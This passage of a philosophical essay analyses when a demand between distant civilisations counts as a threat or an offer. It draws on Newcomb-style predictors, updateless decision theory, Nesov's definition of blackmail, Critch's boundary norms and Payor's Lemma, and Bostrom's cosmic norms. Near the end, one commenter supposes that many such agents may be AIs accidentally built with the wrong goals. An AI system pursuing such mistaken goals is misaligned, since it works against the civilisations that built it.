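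The Smiths may also predict more crudely, by sorting people into categories instead of modelling how they decide. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that functional decision theory is unclear about this kind of predictor in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor decides whether to put money in a box by predicting what you will choose. Your choice may have no bearing on the prediction. Or imagining that you chose differently may mean imagining that earlier participants, who had decision functions too, also chose differently.

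If the Smiths expect payment because most civilisations like the Gardeners pay, they would still expect it from a Gardener civilisation that refuses. The first reading therefore gives *n* = −100, and the demand is an offer. On the second reading, the whole category refuses, so *n* = 0 and the demand is a threat.

### When the policy is chosen

The result also depends on what the Gardeners know when they choose their policy. Suppose they are already certain that the Smiths predicted payment and will strip the planet if they don't receive it. The Gardeners then lose 30 by paying and 100 by refusing, so they should pay if they are choosing only for this situation.

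Now suppose the Gardeners choose before learning what the Smiths have predicted, and the Smiths predict correctly with probability *r*. Since the Gardeners can't see whether the Smiths have made a threat, a policy of paying always costs them 30. A policy of refusing loses them 100 when the Smiths wrongly expect payment, or 100(1 − *r*) on average, so refusing is better when *r* is above 0.7. An updateless agent keeps refusing even after learning that the Smiths predicted wrongly. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that it might also ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. The Smiths could likewise commit themselves whatever they predict, which raises the problem of who commits first again.

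Nesov suggested a definition of blackmail based on choosing in advance. Someone is being blackmailed when he wishes the situation weren't happening and the right response is the one that makes it as improbable as possible. He gives up something in the world he is in to make better worlds more likely. Another commenter objected that this also describes a nuclear blackmailer, who commits himself to a disastrous war to make resistance less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can still decide not to threaten anyone, so he controls how good the alternatives are as well as how likely they are, while the victim controls only how likely they are.

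The Gardeners could choose even earlier, before they know whether they will make or receive demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that an updateless agent in this position might decide never to extort anyone, if its decision is strongly correlated with other agents' decisions. Leverage gives the Smiths paperclips worth 20 and leaves the Gardeners 30 worse off. Someone equally likely to be on either side would lose 5 on average if agents generally extorted and gave in to extortion, and nothing if they did neither. Agents who rewrote their aims to collect the same 20 would do no better.

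This baseline treats both punishment and the project differently. Suppose copying people without consent gives the copiers 30 but takes 80 from the people's own civilisation. Someone equally likely to be on either side would lose 25 on average if everyone allowed such copying, so she would want an effective punishment for it, as long as the punishment was rarely needed. If the metal is worth only 15 to the Smiths, she would also want them to spare the planet for nothing, so a demand for paperclips in return looks less like an ordinary offer.

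This makes the result depend on which roles the agent thought it might have had, and how likely it thought each was. An agent that gives itself a 95% chance of being the extorter has much less reason to renounce extortion. Bostrom mentions a related reason for choosing early. People who don't yet know their own situation may have selfish reasons to do what morality requires that they lose once they know more.

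### Norms among distant agents

If distant agents shared some norms, those norms could supply a moral baseline. Critch thinks such agents might share norms, and argues that deals between pairs of civilisations matter less than norms that many civilisations could discover by reasoning about what others would accept. Civilisations could refuse to deal with any that break the norms.

The usual story about such agreements has one civilisation simulating another that is simulating it, and so on without end. Critch says proofs are cheaper, and relies on a result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. Suppose we can prove that *x* will hold if "a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true" is itself provable. The argument then runs:

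1. If *x* is true, then it is true that a proof of *x* would be enough.
2. So if *x* is provable, it is also provable that a proof of *x* would be enough.
3. By the supposition, *x* then holds. So a proof of *x* would indeed be enough.
4. We have now proved this, so by the supposition *x* holds.

The reasoning needs no simulation and ends after a few lines. But the lemma applies to any statement that meets its condition, so something else has to select the norm. The lemma could equally support a practice of paying the Smiths whatever they ask, if the Gardeners were disposed to reason about payment this way.

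Critch's candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, which people should cross only with consent. He thinks many different beings would find these boundaries obvious and expect others to do so too. This works well in the punishment case, since copying people without their consent seems to cross a boundary. It works less well for leverage, because the Smiths strip an uninhabited planet in their own region and so cross no boundary of the Gardeners, who only dislike what happens there. Respect for boundaries alone would give *n* = −100, which would make the threat an offer. To count it as a threat, the Gardeners would need a further norm against harming things because someone else cares about them.

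One commenter asked Critch why civilisations wouldn't instead work out their values and merge them into a single utility function. He replied that they would still need norms about how to merge, such as whether to add or multiply their utilities, and that one of them might have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. This is another case of an agent gaining by rewriting its aims, and it affects exchanges of benefits as well as threats.

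The commenter who asked about merging also suggested that most of the agents might be AIs that other civilisations accidentally built with the wrong goals. That would make it even harder to work out how the agents deal with each other. Another commenter found Critch's arguments unpersuasive. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey the norms automatically.

Bostrom also thinks there may be cosmic norms, set by whichever agents have the most influence at the largest scale. He thinks these agents might be united, independent or in open conflict. Even enemies might support a common norm, he says, just as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

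A 2026 forum post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, describes how such norms could form. Civilisations might meet, influence each other from a distance, or choose similar policies because they reason alike. The post describes the last route as the most speculative, since very different civilisations may use different decision theories and model each other badly. It also distinguishes norms, which last because several agents expect each other to keep them, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort.

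In the punishment case, the Smiths are enforcing a norm if many civilisations object to copying people without consent. If only the Smiths object, they are using leverage to get what they want, and their demand may be a threat on the moral baseline. The Smiths have an obvious reason to present any demand as a norm. The Gardeners can't ask anyone else, so they have to predict whether other civilisations would object.
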